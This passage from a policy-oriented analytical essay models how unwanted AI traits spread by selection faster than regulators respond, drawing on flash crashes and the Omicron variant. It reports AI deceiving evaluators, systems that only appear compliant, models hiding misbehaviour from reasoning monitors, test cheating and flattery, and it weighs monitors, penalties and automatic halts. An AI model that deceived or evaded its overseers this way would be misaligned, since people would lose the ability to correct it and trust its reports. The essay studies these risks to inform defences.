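| 2.1 years | 10% | 5 years | 6.6 years |
| 4.5 years | 20% | 10 years | 17 years |
| 5.7 years | 28% | 13 years | 35 years |
| 7 years | 38% | 16 years | Never |

The point of no return is at 30%, where the weakened remedy only just cancels the advantage. People would still hold a large majority then, so a response that waited until they were a minority would come too late. Recovery becomes much slower well before it becomes impossible, and that slowdown could serve as a warning.

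The 35-year case, in which people regain their influence slowly, would be a disaster for those living through it, but it would not be permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves that term for cases where people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back.

#### Is the power to respond really shrinking?

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) collects some evidence that people lose skills when AI takes over the work. Students who had practised with GPT-4 scored 17% lower on an exam without it. Doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks to find growths in the colon found them 21% less often without it. Twelve weeks is short compared with any of the legal lags, so people could lose the skills they need to notice a problem before a law arrives.

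Park and colleagues combine such findings in a model where people learn by practising and forget what they delegate. The model has two stable states, one in which people keep their skills and one in which they have almost none. In the simulations, people keep more than 80% of their capability while AI is below 80% of expert level, but 16% if AI reaches 90%. Once their capability has fallen far enough, taking the AI away hardly helps, because people need some skill to learn more.

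There is better evidence that skills decline than that they collapse. Park and colleagues fit the model to a single measured decline for each practical skill, which can't distinguish a threshold from a steady loss. Their larger test tracks school mathematics scores in 15 countries against internet use, but many other things changed in those schools at the same time. GPT-4's exam scores already put it past the critical level in March 2023. The model does suggest that having people do a fifth of the work without AI would be a modest precaution. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a similar spiral in public institutions over several decades, but offers no data to support that timescale.

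In their work on coevolution, Lo and Zhao find that reliable AI can weaken human control. In their model, people who stay independent of AI are at a disadvantage, and independence helps them only when AI fails. Selection among people keeps a fraction of them independent, equal to the chance of a failure divided by the size of that disadvantage. The penalty that people can impose on unhelpful AI is proportional to this fraction. Suppose the disadvantage is 30%, the chance of a failure in each human generation is 6%, and a fully independent population could cut an unhelpful system's copying by half. Then only a fifth of people stay independent, and the penalty falls from 50% to 10%. If helping people reduces an AI system's growth by 20%, the penalty no longer makes helping worthwhile.

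In this model, faster AI generations can strengthen control. If each AI generation carries a separate risk of failure, more generations in a human lifetime mean more failures, so more people stay independent. This change happens through human reproduction, which is far too slow to matter for most of the lags considered here. But firms could drop their own backup skills for the same reason within a few budget rounds.

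### Support that starts too late

In Lo and Zhao's Proposition 8, once people stop restricting which AI systems may replicate, helpful systems need some other advantage, such as extra resources from the people they help. If this support is already in place when the restrictions end, selection favours helpful behaviour from then on. If it starts later, the share of helpful systems falls in the meantime and then has to recover. If it never starts, the least helpful type present eventually dominates.

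The gap between the end of the restrictions and the start of support plays the role of *L*, and the recovery formula gives the cost. Take the earlier example in which helping reduces a system's growth by 5%, so that a type that always helps falls to 0.077 times its starting ratio in 50 generations. People then start to reward helpful systems with extra resources worth 10% of what a system normally has for copying. Leaving aside failures that hit all copies at once, the time to recover depends on how accurately people can tell who is helping:

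| Rewards that go to the right systems | Helpful type's advantage per generation | Generations to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.049 | 53 |
| 80% | 0.010 | 263 |
| 70% | Below zero | Never |

If a generation takes three months, the delay lasts 12.5 years. Recovery then takes 13 years if the test for helpfulness is perfectly accurate, or 66 years if it is 80% accurate. At 70% accuracy, so much of the reward goes to unhelpful systems that systems still gain nothing overall by helping. A late programme can therefore fail even if it is generous, and an accurate test may help more than a bigger budget.

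Support can also come after the last helpful systems have disappeared, and then it achieves nothing unless a developer has kept their parameters.

#### A race with an uncertain winner

In another part of the model, the strength of people's response depends on the size of the population. A larger population can repair more AI systems after failures, which makes it more worthwhile for AI to help people and be repaired first. Helpful AI then lets the population grow. A decline can also reinforce itself, because fewer people make fewer repairs, AI becomes less helpful, and the population shrinks further.

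If AI systems can also repair themselves and grow quickly without people, people are in a race to make AI helpful enough before it becomes abundant. In Lo and Zhao's simulation, people need AI to help at least 32% of the time once it is abundant, and AI starts below that level. In one run, five failures in the first human generation slow AI's growth. The human population grows, and AI becomes more helpful, passing 32% by the fourth generation. Another run from the same starting point has only one failure in the first generation. AI becomes abundant too soon, and the human population declines towards zero. People won within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs, so in this case nobody could tell from the starting conditions whether the point of no return had passed.

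The race is only an illustration, because Lo and Zhao assume how AI affects human population growth instead of deriving it from an economic model. They also assume that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to whatever currently grows fastest. In practice, as they acknowledge, it would lag behind, and this delay could change which side wins the race.

If AI systems cannot repair themselves at all, the model has no point of no return for people. As the human population shrinks, people can make fewer repairs, and each failure destroys more of the AI systems. Eventually there is too little AI left to do much harm, and the human population recovers.

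## What trading algorithms and virus variants show

Nobody has measured how fast an AI value trait spreads against how fast people can correct it. For stock-market crashes and COVID-19, there are dates for both the fast process and the slow response, so one can check how far the response fell behind and how much the delay mattered.

### Price moves that end before anyone can react

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched US stock prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for sudden moves. (*Scientific Reports* published the study in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*.) They counted a move as a crash if the price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and fell by more than 0.8%, all in less than 1.5 seconds. A spike was a rise that met the equivalent conditions.

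They found 18,520 such events, or about 14 per trading day. In one, a stock lost 14% of its price in 25 milliseconds, and in another, a stock gained 26% in the same amount of time.

The study's main claim is that these events change in character at about the speed of human reactions. The sizes of events longer than a second followed a power law, in which each doubling of size makes an event rarer by a fixed factor. Price moves over hours and days follow similar laws. The fit broke down when the researchers included spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds or crashes shorter than about 650. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to see that her king is in checkmate, and most people need about a second to notice a signal and act on it. Johnson and colleagues concluded that people and machines set prices together on longer timescales, while machines alone set them on shorter ones.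 They suggest that crashes have the lower threshold because most investors own shares and respond to a fall as fast as they can.

They attribute the events to crowding, in which many algorithms use the same strategy. An algorithm that must act within milliseconds can consider only a little recent history, which leaves it few strategies to choose from. In their model, traders who look at the last *m* price moves have 2^(m+1) strategies between them. With *m* at 3 there are 16, so among 1,000 algorithms many will use the same one and sell at the same moment. Doubling the number of traders doubles the price swings when traders outnumber strategies, but raises them by only about 41% when strategies outnumber traders. The model also suggests that adding traders whose strategies oppose the most popular ones should make the events about ten times smaller.

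#### Did machines cause them?

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blamed market rules instead. They examined 5,140 events from four especially turbulent months and traced 68% of them to "intermarket sweep orders". Such an order tells one exchange to trade immediately, without looking for better prices elsewhere. The sender has to respect only the best displayed price at each other exchange, so a large order can use up many of one exchange's offers while better ones remain unused at other exchanges. On October 7, 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell by 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds, in 58 trades, the last 57 of which were marked as sweep orders. What looks like many algorithms acting together may therefore be a single trader with a large order. However, more than a quarter of the events fitted neither of the two mechanisms they defined, and their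 explanation doesn't account for a threshold near human reaction times.

Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, applied nearly the same definition to 100 heavily traded stocks per year and counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 444 were in American Airlines stock on a single day in January. The gap between buying and selling prices widened before the events began, and the biggest jumps tended to come with small trading volumes. The researchers conclude that the events happen when few offers are left in the market, and that it makes no difference whether people or machines withdrew them. The last point is an inference, because their data don't identify traders.

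The threshold could partly be an effect of sample size. Events lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000, so a minimum duration of one second excludes most of the data, and any curve is harder to reject with fewer observations. But Johnson and colleagues report that other statistics show the same transition.

I would put little weight on a separate "machine ecology", then, but the durations are not in dispute.

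A person who needs a second to react takes 40 times as long as a 25-millisecond crash, so anything that limits the damage has to be in place before the crash starts.

### The Flash Crash and 16 years of response

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell 900 points in less than five minutes and regained most of the loss in the next 15. The official inquiry pointed to a large investor's automated order to sell $4.1 billion of E-mini futures, which are contracts on the S&P 500 stock index.

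Gensler (2010), in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Senate Committee on Banking*, explained how such an order could go wrong. Gensler chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. The algorithm was set to make up about 9% of trading volume, on the theory that a busy market can absorb more sales. That afternoon, volume was ten times its usual level, but buyers were disappearing. The algorithm finished in about 21 minutes a sale that might normally have taken hours. Like the misguided evaluator in Lo and Zhao's model, it followed a measure that no longer matched what its user wanted.

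CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, disputed the order's importance. It said the investor made less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline.

The exchange's own software responded first. At 2:45:28 pm, it stopped E-mini trading for five seconds because the next trade would have set off a chain of automatic sell orders. Prices were higher when trading resumed. CME Group says the pause led to the recovery by giving traders time to place new orders. The exchange has an interest in that explanation, and one pause at the bottom of one crash can't prove it, but the timing is consistent with it.

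Other safeguards helped less. The New York Stock Exchange could switch a falling stock to a slower manual auction, but only on its own floor. The crash never triggered the existing market-wide circuit breakers. Individual stocks kept trading at what the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, called "clearly irrational prices".

The table follows the response from there.

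| Date | Step | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| May 6, 2010 | Five-second pause in E-mini futures | None |
| May 18, 2010 | Preliminary official report | 12 days |
| June 10, 2010 | SEC approves circuit breakers for single stocks | 35 days |
| Sept 10, 2010 | SEC extends them to about 1,000 companies | 4 months |
| Sept 30, 2010 | Final official report | Almost 5 months |
| July 11, 2012 | SEC orders a complete audit trail of trading | 26 months |
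| Apr 8, 2013 | Price limits start as a pilot | 35 months |
| Apr 11, 2019 | SEC makes the price limits permanent | Almost 9 years |
| 2020 | The audit trail covers trading activity | About 10 years |
| Nov 2026 | SEC proposes to take over the audit trail | 16½ years |

The report dates come from the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Regulators introduced a rule to pause trading in single stocks almost four months before the final report, much as OpenAI withdrew its flattering update before it fully understood the cause. The rule stopped trading in a stock on every exchange for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes (SEC, 2010). It first covered the S&P 500, and in September the SEC added the rest of the Russell 1000, a broader index.

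A rule like that reacts only after the price has moved, so a stock that loses 14% in 25 milliseconds has finished falling before the pause begins. The replacement, "limit up-limit down", blocks trades outside a band around the recent price and pauses the stock if it stays at the edge of the band. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) cites evidence that the limits reduced extreme short-lived swings compared with the earlier breakers, though the result depended on the method of analysis. In more than 90% of cases, a stock that reached its limit left it within five seconds.

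The same order also describes problems. One analysis found that pauses and cancelled trades in less heavily traded securities became more common than under the old breakers, possibly because the bands were based on bad opening prices. Turbulent trading on the morning of August 24, 2015, exposed flaws in how stocks reopened after a pause. Although automatic safeguards can act in a fraction of a second, the exchanges took more than two years, until November 2017, to put the repairs into operation.

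The limits cap the damage from a sudden move, but they also did not end the small events, because most moves stay within the band. For most large stocks the band is 5% either way, and the average event in Golub and colleagues' data moved the price by about 2.5%.

Building a system to diagnose crashes took longest. Crenshaw (2023), in *Statement Regarding the Order Approving an Amendment*, recalls that regulators had to piece the Flash Crash together from many separate sources. The SEC (2012) therefore told exchanges to record every order, change, cancellation and trade in one system. Most brokers were to report to it within two years of the plan's approval, which came in 2016. SIFMA, a trade association that criticises the system, says in *Government in the Dark* that it began covering trading in 2020. InvestmentNews' *SEC delays parts of market surveillance initiative until 2024* (2022)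 reports that some parts were delayed by another two years, while opponents, including an SEC commissioner, wanted to scrap the project.

People kept arguing about the system's cost and about privacy. The exchanges' initial budget for 2025 was about $249 million, according to the SEC. In 2026, the SEC asked the public whether the rules should change. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) describes the latest plan, under which the SEC would run the system itself with money from Congress. Comments are due by January 25, 2027.

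### Omicron and the updated vaccine

A price crash has no offspring. A virus variant does, so the formulas for *s* and *L* apply to it directly.

The United States confirmed its first case of Omicron, a variant of the COVID-19 virus, on December 1, 2021. Nearly all American cases were then Delta, an older variant. On December 28, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated Omicron's share of cases at 22.5% for the week ending December 18 and 58.6% for the week after. The log odds rose from −1.24 to 0.35, which gives

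*s* = 0.35 − (−1.24) ≈ 1.6 per week

or about 83 a year. That is roughly six times the middle estimate for GPT-4o's successors in ChatGPT. At this rate, a variant goes from 1% to half of all cases in about three weeks.

The CDC's first estimate shows how unreliable early figures can be. On December 20, it put Omicron at 73.2% for the week ending December 18, up from 12.6% the week before. Those figures imply an advantage of 2.9 a week, almost twice the later estimate. Laboratories need weeks to sequence samples, so the CDC uses a model to estimate the most recent weeks, and the model projected too steep a rise. The CDC later corrected the 73.2% to 22.5%, a difference of about ten days of growth.

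The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first updated boosters in the United States on August 31, 2022, 39 weeks after the first confirmed case. So

*sL* ≈ 1.6 × 39 ≈ 62

The CDC's early estimate of Omicron's share of cases was 0.4% for the week ending December 4, which makes the limit for staying below half 5.5. To stay within that limit, a response had to change Omicron's growth within about three and a half weeks. The updated vaccine came eight months too late. The figure of 62 doesn't measure harm, however, because Omicron already had about 98% of cases by January 8, and most of the remaining delay couldn't raise its share any further.

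Manufacturers had tested boosters matched to BA.1, the first Omicron strain to spread widely, but a close relative, BA.2, overtook it in March 2022, and BA.5 led by early July. At the end of June, the FDA asked for boosters that matched BA.4 and BA.5, which share the same spike protein. It authorised them two months later, relying partly on human trials of the BA.1 version rather than waiting for trials of the new one. About two months after that, BA.5 fell below half of cases. Even this very quick update therefore matched the leading strain only briefly, although the vaccine still resembled the strains that immediately followed, which descended from BA.5.

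#### What the old vaccines still did

The original vaccines were much worse at preventing infection with Omicron than with Delta, but they still kept many people out of hospital. In the CDC's weekly report of January 2022, Thompson and colleagues compared patients in ten states. While Omicron was dominant, two doses of an mRNA vaccine were 57% effective against hospitalisation at least six months after the second dose, and a third dose raised that to 90%. For visits to emergency departments and urgent care clinics, the figures were 38% and 82%.

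This protection faded. A month later, in the same publication, Ferdinands and colleagues found that a third dose was 91% effective against hospitalisation in the first two months but 78% effective by the fourth. The third dose also didn't prevent a winter in which more than 2,000 Americans a day died of COVID-19 at the peak.

The updated vaccine arrived far too late to keep Omicron in the minority, but it still prevented serious illness. Tenforde and colleagues reported in December 2022 that it reduced the risk of hospitalisation by 38% to 45% among people who had already had at least two doses of the older vaccine, depending on how long ago they had the last one. Some of that benefit came from having a recent dose, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of changing the vaccine's target.

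### Were automatic, general responses better?

The trading pause and the older vaccines were both ready before the trouble started. Nobody had to meet to trigger the pause or decide which variant immune memory should fight. But people had to design, approve and roll out the updated vaccine and the audit trail while the processes they addressed continued.

Drugs for COVID-19 allow a closer comparison, since doctors used them against the same virus in the same years. Antibody drugs attach to particular spots on the spike protein, which changed from variant to variant. The FDA restricted two of these drugs in January 2022 because they didn't work against Omicron, withdrew a third that April because of the BA.2 subvariant, and no longer authorised any of the early ones by January 2023. Paxlovid, a pill that the FDA authorised in December 2021, blocks an enzyme the virus needs to copy itself.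 That enzyme changed much less, and Paxlovid, with its broader target, remained useful against one variant after another.

An automatic, general safeguard also needs a suitable trigger. The market-wide circuit breakers were automatic and general, but they didn't halt trading on May 6, 2010, because their threshold was too high. The price limits helped in most cases but misfired in August 2015. Someone has to set the trigger in advance and revise it when it turns out to be wrong, and automatic halts for AI systems would also require this.

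A general response can also reduce harm without affecting shares. If masks cut the spread of Delta and Omicron by the same proportion per week, fewer people fall ill, but Omicron displaces Delta just as fast. A general response can even help the newcomer. Part of Omicron's advantage came from infecting people who were still immune to Delta, so vaccines saved lives but also made conditions more favourable to Omicron. Similarly, a rule that slows every AI agent equally would limit what careless agents can do each month, but it wouldn't by itself stop them from becoming the majority.

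The comparison with AI is loose in other ways. Price spikes aren't inherited traits, and many reverse without any correction, so they provide evidence about reaction speed but little about displacement. Viruses reproduce and compete, but their mutations are random, whereas AI developers choose each system's successor, increasingly with help from AI systems. That choice could make an unwanted trait spread faster than random variation would allow. It could also make the trait easier to remove, since OpenAI restored the older GPT-4o in about a day, while no health agency can remove a virus from every patient that quickly.

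Regulators could see a stock trading at an absurd price, and laboratories could agree on which variant a patient had. Neither case involves values, and an AI regulator would need an accepted test of values before it could set a trigger for intervention.

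## Who sets the pace of selection, and how it can be changed

An AI model spreads because a company trains it, an operator starts copies and customers pay for the copies' work. Each of them could stop, whereas a virus variant spreads whether or not anyone wants it to. If people do the selecting, they may be able to slow selection or change its direction, rather than only trying to keep up with it.

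### Breeding and wild evolution

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts from a definition of natural selection broad enough to cover dog breeding but reaches a conclusion that holds only for blind selection. They accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Dogs in a kennel meet them too, since they differ, resemble their parents and have unequal numbers of puppies. But the conditions don't specify who decides which dogs breed. In the wild, an animal that grabs food and drives off rivals usually leaves more offspring. A breeder who wants a gentle dog won't breed from one that bites, so selection in a kennel can produce the opposite of selfishness.

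They add that competition between companies needn't make products more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce standards. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy.

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI can fail in many more ways than an aircraft or a reactor, and that developers understand its inner workings less well. They reply that farmers bred plants for millennia without understanding genetics. This is only partly reassuring, because they also say that some of those farmers' potatoes turned out poisonous.

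Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Farmers selected for milk or fur, which had no effect on their control of the animals, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might affect whether they can control AI. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs now far outplay grandmasters and are no harder to control. This is weak evidence about agents, because a chess program can only move pieces.

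A breeder also has to judge by behaviour. Müller and colleagues point out that this makes rare, catastrophic failures hard to find. If an agent fails disastrously once in a million tasks, a developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of never seeing the failure.

The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people breed AI. Anyone can copy and modify an openly available model, and Müller and colleagues compare this to an ecosystem. Boudry compares it to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and dogs for different purposes. He thinks this variety makes it less likely that all lines evolve towards the same dangerous type. This variety helps only to the extent that breeders want different things, and nearly all AI operators want to spend less on computing.

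Both sides agree that AI systems reproducing without human supervision would be dangerous. But human values can be displaced without unsupervised reproduction or selfish AI. The purchasing company decides which agents to copy every month, and its choices still eliminate the habit of checking contracts. The objection therefore weakens the prediction that markets will produce power-hungry AI much more than the prediction that human-favouring values will lose share.

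### What buyers select for

The economist Tyler Cowen expects customers to be fairly good at breeding AI models. In a March 2026 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, he argues that a model "reproduces" when it pleases him, because he then buys the next version, and the developer earns more and makes more of what sells. This rewards usefulness, but also sycophancy (flattering users).

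Evolution can even preserve a preference that harms those who have it. Cowen writes that some women may prefer unfaithful men and have unfaithful sons, who spread their genes widely and so keep the preference alive. He sees nothing comparable in the market for AI. The campaign to keep GPT-4o may be a mild counterexample, if the critic was right that some people defended the model because it flattered them.

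Cowen's main exception is the military, which will pay for models that are good at killing and follow orders. He sees the danger in the people who give the orders rather than in the models, and suggests that a larger consumer market could be a counterweight. He leaves open whether models for the financial industry will evolve more like consumer models or military ones.

The best answer to Cowen is that buyers reward only what they notice or pay for. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to traits that buyers don't reward. Each run had 20 agents, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of currency for any answer. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The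 other ignored mistakes but charged agents one unit for every token (a short piece of text) they wrote.

When an agent ran out of money, the researchers replaced it and gave the new agent a reworded copy of a highly profitable survivor's instructions. The agents had no information about the payment rule or their own performance.

Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% when agents lost money for mistakes. When they were charged for words instead, they wrote about half as much and accuracy fell to 10%. Instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" had spread because agents that skip their working write less, but those agents also get more sums wrong. When the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy drifted upwards, so rewording the instructions doesn't alone explain the fall.

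The results allow a rough estimate of a growth advantage. In the market that charged for words, the most successful founding agent's line grew from 5% of the population to an average of 93%, a gain of about 0.23 in log odds per round. Part of that gain is luck, since the largest line also reached 32%, a gain of 0.09 per round, when removals were random. The researchers also chose the harsh bankruptcy rule, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about real markets. The direction of the change is better evidence, because most real operators pay for tokens.

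Pilgrim and colleagues expect unreliable agents to do poorly wherever someone checks their work, just as a customer would soon notice a calculator that is wrong nine times out of ten. The risk is greater where nobody checks, as with the hidden fees in the purchasing example. Testing agents one by one may not help, according to *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), because every agent can pass while competition increases the share that barely pass.

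#### Buyers who can't afford to be choosy

Competition among companies that buy AI can also favor careless agents. Suppose some companies prefer careful agents, which cost more, but their customers can't tell the difference. If companies with careless agents grow by 7% a year and those with careful agents by 4%, careful agents lose market share even if no company switches.

But the advantage is only 0.028 a year, so the careful companies would take 77 years to fall from 90% of the market to half. Imitation could shift the market much faster than growth does, because a manager who sees a rival cut costs can switch agents within a week. How quickly competition overrides a buyer's preferences therefore depends mainly on how readily companies copy each other. Airlines avoided this problem partly because safety rules applied to all of them at once.

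### When AI systems design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) covers a case in which people keep control of resources but not design. Each AI program proposes successors, and people decide how much computing power to give them. That amount is the program's fitness. Successors can differ radically from their parents, and they never return to an earlier design, so Harris models the possible designs as an endlessly branching tree.

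A program's long-term success then depends on all its descendants. A program that gets a lot of computing power but designs poor successors eventually disappears. Fitness may not rise, and in some trees it falls towards zero. Harris rules this out by assuming that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least a small fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy that only copies itself. Good designs can then persist while other programs try new ones, and nearly the whole population ends up close to the highest fitness it can reach.

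Harris next splits fitness into two parts:

fitness = computing power earned by real capability + computing power earned by deceiving evaluators

A program gets the most computing power only if it gets as much as it can from both capability and deception. Suppose capability can bring a program up to ten units and deception can add one more. The population then moves towards programs that get eleven units, which are as capable and deceptive as possible. This doesn't require any program to want anything, and people control all the computing power throughout.

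This helps to answer Boudry and Friederich, who see no compelling reason in *The Selfish Machine* to expect deception to build up over many generations without provoking developers to select against it. In Harris's model, it builds up because evaluators reward it without recognising it. Boudry counters that developers retrain models when they find signs of deception, which puts deceptive models at a disadvantage. Whether selection favours deception then depends on how much of it evaluators miss. If they find it often enough, the second term turns negative and selection removes the trait.

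The model has other limits. Harris assumes that capability and deception evolve independently, but a program that puts effort into impressing people may have less left for its work. Evaluators in the model never learn, and AI systems never communicate. The theorem also describes only the end state, not how long it takes to get there. If deception raised a line's computing power by 2% per round and nothing else differed, the line would need about 230 rounds to grow from 1% to half of all computing power.

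Harris suggests using automatic, objective tests instead of human judgment to allocate computing power. That would remove the specific reward for deceiving people, though Harris accepts that programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. Accuracy collapsed under Pilgrim and colleagues' token charge, even though the charge was perfectly objective.

### Three ways to change the outcome

People can therefore set the pace of selection, but often set it by accident. Whether they can respond in time depends on *sL*, which can also be written as

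*sL* = (advantage per generation × lag) / length of a generation

With a release every 57 days and a lag of four years, a trait with an advantage of 0.1 per release grows from 5% to 41% before the remedy takes effect (see the earlier table). Halving the advantage, halving the lag or doubling the time between releases would each limit it to 16%, and all three together would limit it to 7%. The three changes have different drawbacks, and only a change in the growth advantage can make the displaced trait spread again.

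### Changing the growth advantage

Purchasing rules and liability change how much careless behaviour costs. Pilgrim and colleagues' averages allow a rough estimate of how large a fine for mistakes would have to be. Careful agents wrote 443 tokens per answer and got 94% of answers right, while silent agents wrote 160 and got 10% right. If a market charged for both tokens and mistakes, careful agents would pay for 28,300 more tokens per 100 answers but get 84 fewer fines. The two types would earn the same if each fine were about 340 times the price of a token, and careful agents would earn more if it were larger.

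That assumes someone checks every answer. If the buyer checks one in ten, the fine has to be about 3,400 units, more than an agent's starting balance. So an effective liability rule needs either a lot of checking or penalties large enough to ruin a company over one honest mistake. The experiment is good evidence that payment rules can change which traits spread. But it did not test a combined rule or real companies, which can lobby, insure themselves or move their business elsewhere.

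#### Penalties that are too strong

Proposition 7 in Lo and Zhao's work on coevolution gives another reason for caution about large penalties. The model has no failures or rewards. People evaluate AI systems and reduce the copying of any they judge to be self-directed, meaning devoted entirely to their own growth. In the example, a compliant system gives up 10% of its growth to help people. A third type stays self-directed but gives up 15% to look compliant, and a fourth gives up 20% to copy itself beyond human control. Evaluators misjudge one in ten openly self-directed or compliant systems, and they never penalize the other two types.

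If the penalty removes a fraction π of a system's copies, growth relative to an unpenalised self-directed system is 1 − 0.9π for the self-directed type and 0.9 × (1 − 0.1π) for the compliant type. The fourth type stays at 0.80 and never grows fastest in this example.

| Penalty π | Self-directed | Compliant | Only looks compliant | Winner's advantage over the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | Self-directed, by 0.021 |
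| 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.85 | Compliant, by 0.040 |
| 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | Compliant, by 0.027 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | Only looks compliant, by 0.037 |

Selection favours genuine compliance only when the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56. If the penalty is weaker, a self-directed system loses less from it than it would from helping. If the penalty is stronger, compliant systems that evaluators misjudge lose so much that systems that only look compliant do better. With a penalty of 0.9, the type that only looks compliant would start at 1% and overtake the compliant type in about 124 generations, while the evaluations looked excellent.

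In this example, the compliant type has its largest lead at a penalty of about 0.17, close to the lower limit. Better evaluation helps more than tougher punishment. No penalty is too strong when error rates are below 5.6%, and none works when they are above 27%. If looking compliant costs less than complying, no penalty works either, however accurately evaluators judge the other types. Lo and Zhao chose these costs for illustration, so a regulator can't use the numbers directly.

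Lo and Zhao cite some evidence for the mechanism. In a 2025 study, Baker and colleagues penalised AI models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour and kept doing it.

#### Who pays for support

People can give helpful systems more resources instead of punishing unwanted ones. As the earlier calculation showed, this support has to reach the right systems, and someone has to do the checking. In Lo and Zhao's model, the people who check bear the burden while everyone benefits. If everyone shares the benefits equally, selection removes the checkers. Checking can survive if checkers keep some private benefit, but only when enough others already check.

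If a company pays to find out which agents are trustworthy, its competitors can read the results and buy the same agents without sharing the cost. A government could avoid this by paying for the tests itself or by requiring all buyers to contribute.

Support can also become too small as more systems share it. Suppose helping people reduces a system's growth by 5%, and a fund gives each helpful system an extra 10%. Helpful systems then grow faster than the rest. But if their number grows fourfold and the fund stays the same size, each gets only 2.5%, and they fall behind again.

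### Lengthening the generation

A release gate is a condition that a model must meet before its developer can sell it. Rana and Singh propose gates for agents that can copy themselves, pass on changes, modify themselves and use outside tools, and that are subject to selection. Before release, the developer would have to show through tests set in advance that people can still shut the agent down. Agents could not deploy themselves or acquire cloud computing on their own. The developer would also record each variant's ancestry and sign each variant to be able to revoke it later.

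If gates doubled the time between releases, *sL* would halve, provided each release still gave a trait the same advantage. But if developers put twice as many changes into each release, *sL* might not fall at all. Gates on models also would not slow faster cycles. A habit that spreads through agents' shared notes every day would keep spreading between releases.

Slower releases delay fixes as well as new faults. Claude Opus 5 cheated far less in tests than Sonnet 5 and came out only 24 days after it. A longer minimum interval between releases would have made customers wait longer for the better-behaved model.

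Staged deployment limits how many people a fault reaches. If OpenAI had held its flattering GPT-4o update to 5% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users until it had studied the results, about 25 million people would have received it. But the small trial before the launch didn't reveal the flattery, because a trial can only reveal traits that someone measures.

Pauses help most when displacement is fast. If a trait has an advantage of 14 a year, two weeks without any copying or switching would prevent a rise of 0.54 in its log odds, enough to keep it at 5% instead of 8%. With the purchasing company's advantage of 0.35 a year, the same pause would prevent a rise of only 0.013.

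A narrow pause can let most activity continue, as happened in 2026. OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks but still released GPT-6 Astra at the usual interval, and most of the computing power freed by the restrictions on Astra went to other models. A developer that pauses alone may also lose customers to those that don't. If its agents are the careful ones, the pause then reduces the share of careful agents.

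### Shortening the lag

People can greatly shorten the response lag by making decisions in advance. In the earlier example, a regulator needs six months to detect a problem and 18 more to diagnose it, choose a remedy, put it into effect and replace old systems. The table assumes that the unwanted trait starts at 5% and has an advantage of 0.64 a year.

| Preparation | Months until growth changes | *sL* | Unwanted share by then |
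|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 1.28 | 16% |
| Remedy chosen in advance | 16 | 0.85 | 11% |
| Automatic halt to copying | 6 | 0.32 | 7% |
| Automatic halt and detection within a month | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |

The automatic halt saves the most because it changes growth before anyone understands the cause. But it could prevent new copies for up to 18 months, which few companies would accept, so it needs a rule for partial restarts as well as a trigger.

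A standing rule takes less effort but can go out of date. It also requires a remedy that already exists, such as the previous version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored. The signed, revocable agents that Rana and Singh propose would give operators a similar option.

Embedded evaluators work inside a company and can see problems before the public does. METR's stay at Anthropic shows that a leading developer can allow such access, although redactions kept much of the best evidence from the public. METR was measuring the speed of AI research, so its visit doesn't show how quickly an embedded team would detect drift in a value trait.

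AI-assisted monitoring could help most where the evidence already exists but nobody has read it, as with OpenAI's records of the Medicare breach. A monitor that read the logs every night might have found the breach in a day instead of weeks, if it had recognised it. Monitoring would help less with slow drift, because a measurable change takes months to build up, however fast the logs are read.

### When a faster response is worse

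False alarms will trigger some automatic halts. Suppose a company checks its agents every day, each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and a real problem arises once every two years. The company then gets about seven false halts for each real one. Managers would soon raise the threshold or turn off automatic halting.

If errors on different days were independent, requiring a second alarm the next day before halting would cut false halts to about one every 27 years. Even at the fastest advantage estimated for ChatGPT, the log odds would shift by only 0.04 during that extra day, so a small delay can make a system far more usable.

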